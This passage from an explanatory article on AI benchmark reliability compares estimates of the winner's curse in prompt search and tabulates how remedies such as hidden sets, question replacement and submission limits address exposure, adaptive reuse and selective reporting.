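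| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

*Average difference from the reference value, in percentage points.*

The first column of numbers includes more than the winner's curse. The experiments used τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, so a candidate with 40% accuracy received only about 11% more weight than one with 30%. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and the best candidate really is better than average. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the differences mix estimation error with differences between the rules.

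Scoring on held-out halves gives a better estimate, because it also involves picking a single winner but uses different questions to score it. In all four cases, the winner's score on the full pool was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the held-out score. Even this gap slightly overstates the effect of luck, since choosing with half the questions finds somewhat worse winners.

SIREN's guarantee applies only if the evaluation questions had no influence on the search, so it does not hold for a benchmark that developers have already used to design their prompts. SIREN also does not correct for exposure, because a model that has memorised the questions will have equally inflated scores on both halves.

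### What each remedy stops

Organisers mostly rely on hiding questions, replacing them and limiting submissions. The table also includes two changes to how they report scores.

| Remedy | Exposure | Adaptive reuse | Publishing only the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the questions but report scores | Prevents it if the questions stay secret | No effect | No effect |
| Use a second hidden set for final scores only | Prevents it if the questions stay secret | Prevents it on that set during the contest | Removes the luck if entrants choose their entry beforehand |
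| Replace questions regularly | Prevents it for models that finished training earlier | Limits it to the time between replacements | Removes the luck when someone retests the winner |
| Limit submissions | No effect | Slows it | Reduces the gain |
| Publish every score | No effect | May increase it | Lets readers correct for it |

Questions are hard to keep secret when a company owns the model, because outsiders can usually test it only by sending the questions to the company's computers. This is why ARC's organisers call some of their tasks semi-private. Zhang, Da and colleagues had to send out GSM1k's questions in the same way, so they kept a few extra problems that they never sent to anyone. If the main set leaks, a model should score lower on these problems than on the main set. For benchmarks that must be public, OpenAI recommends putting the files behind a password and adding marker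 text that lets developers filter them out of their training data.

Of these measures, only replacing the questions also repairs a test after a leak. However, *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date does not prove a question is clean, and a new question may closely resemble an old one. Frequent replacement also tends to produce small test sets, which make scores noisier.

Old tests also remain in use after their problems become known. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI labels the benchmark of that name "Flawed", and in February 2026 OpenAI recommended replacing it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still included it that November, alongside newer coding tests. Zhang, Da and colleagues tried to avoid this with GSM1k by setting an end date in advance. They promised to publish the test by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%.

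Limits on submissions work best when the test is large. Singh and colleagues suggest that each company should test at most three private variants at a time and publish all their scores. The best of three equally good variants gains only 0.8 standard errors by luck, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. But a company could still test three new variants every month. On a benchmark as small as ARC-AGI-1's private set, even one exact score reveals more information than the budget for a five-point gap allows. Reporting separate scores for each task weakens a limit further, because Allouah and Duchi's attack on several criteria gets more information from each submission.
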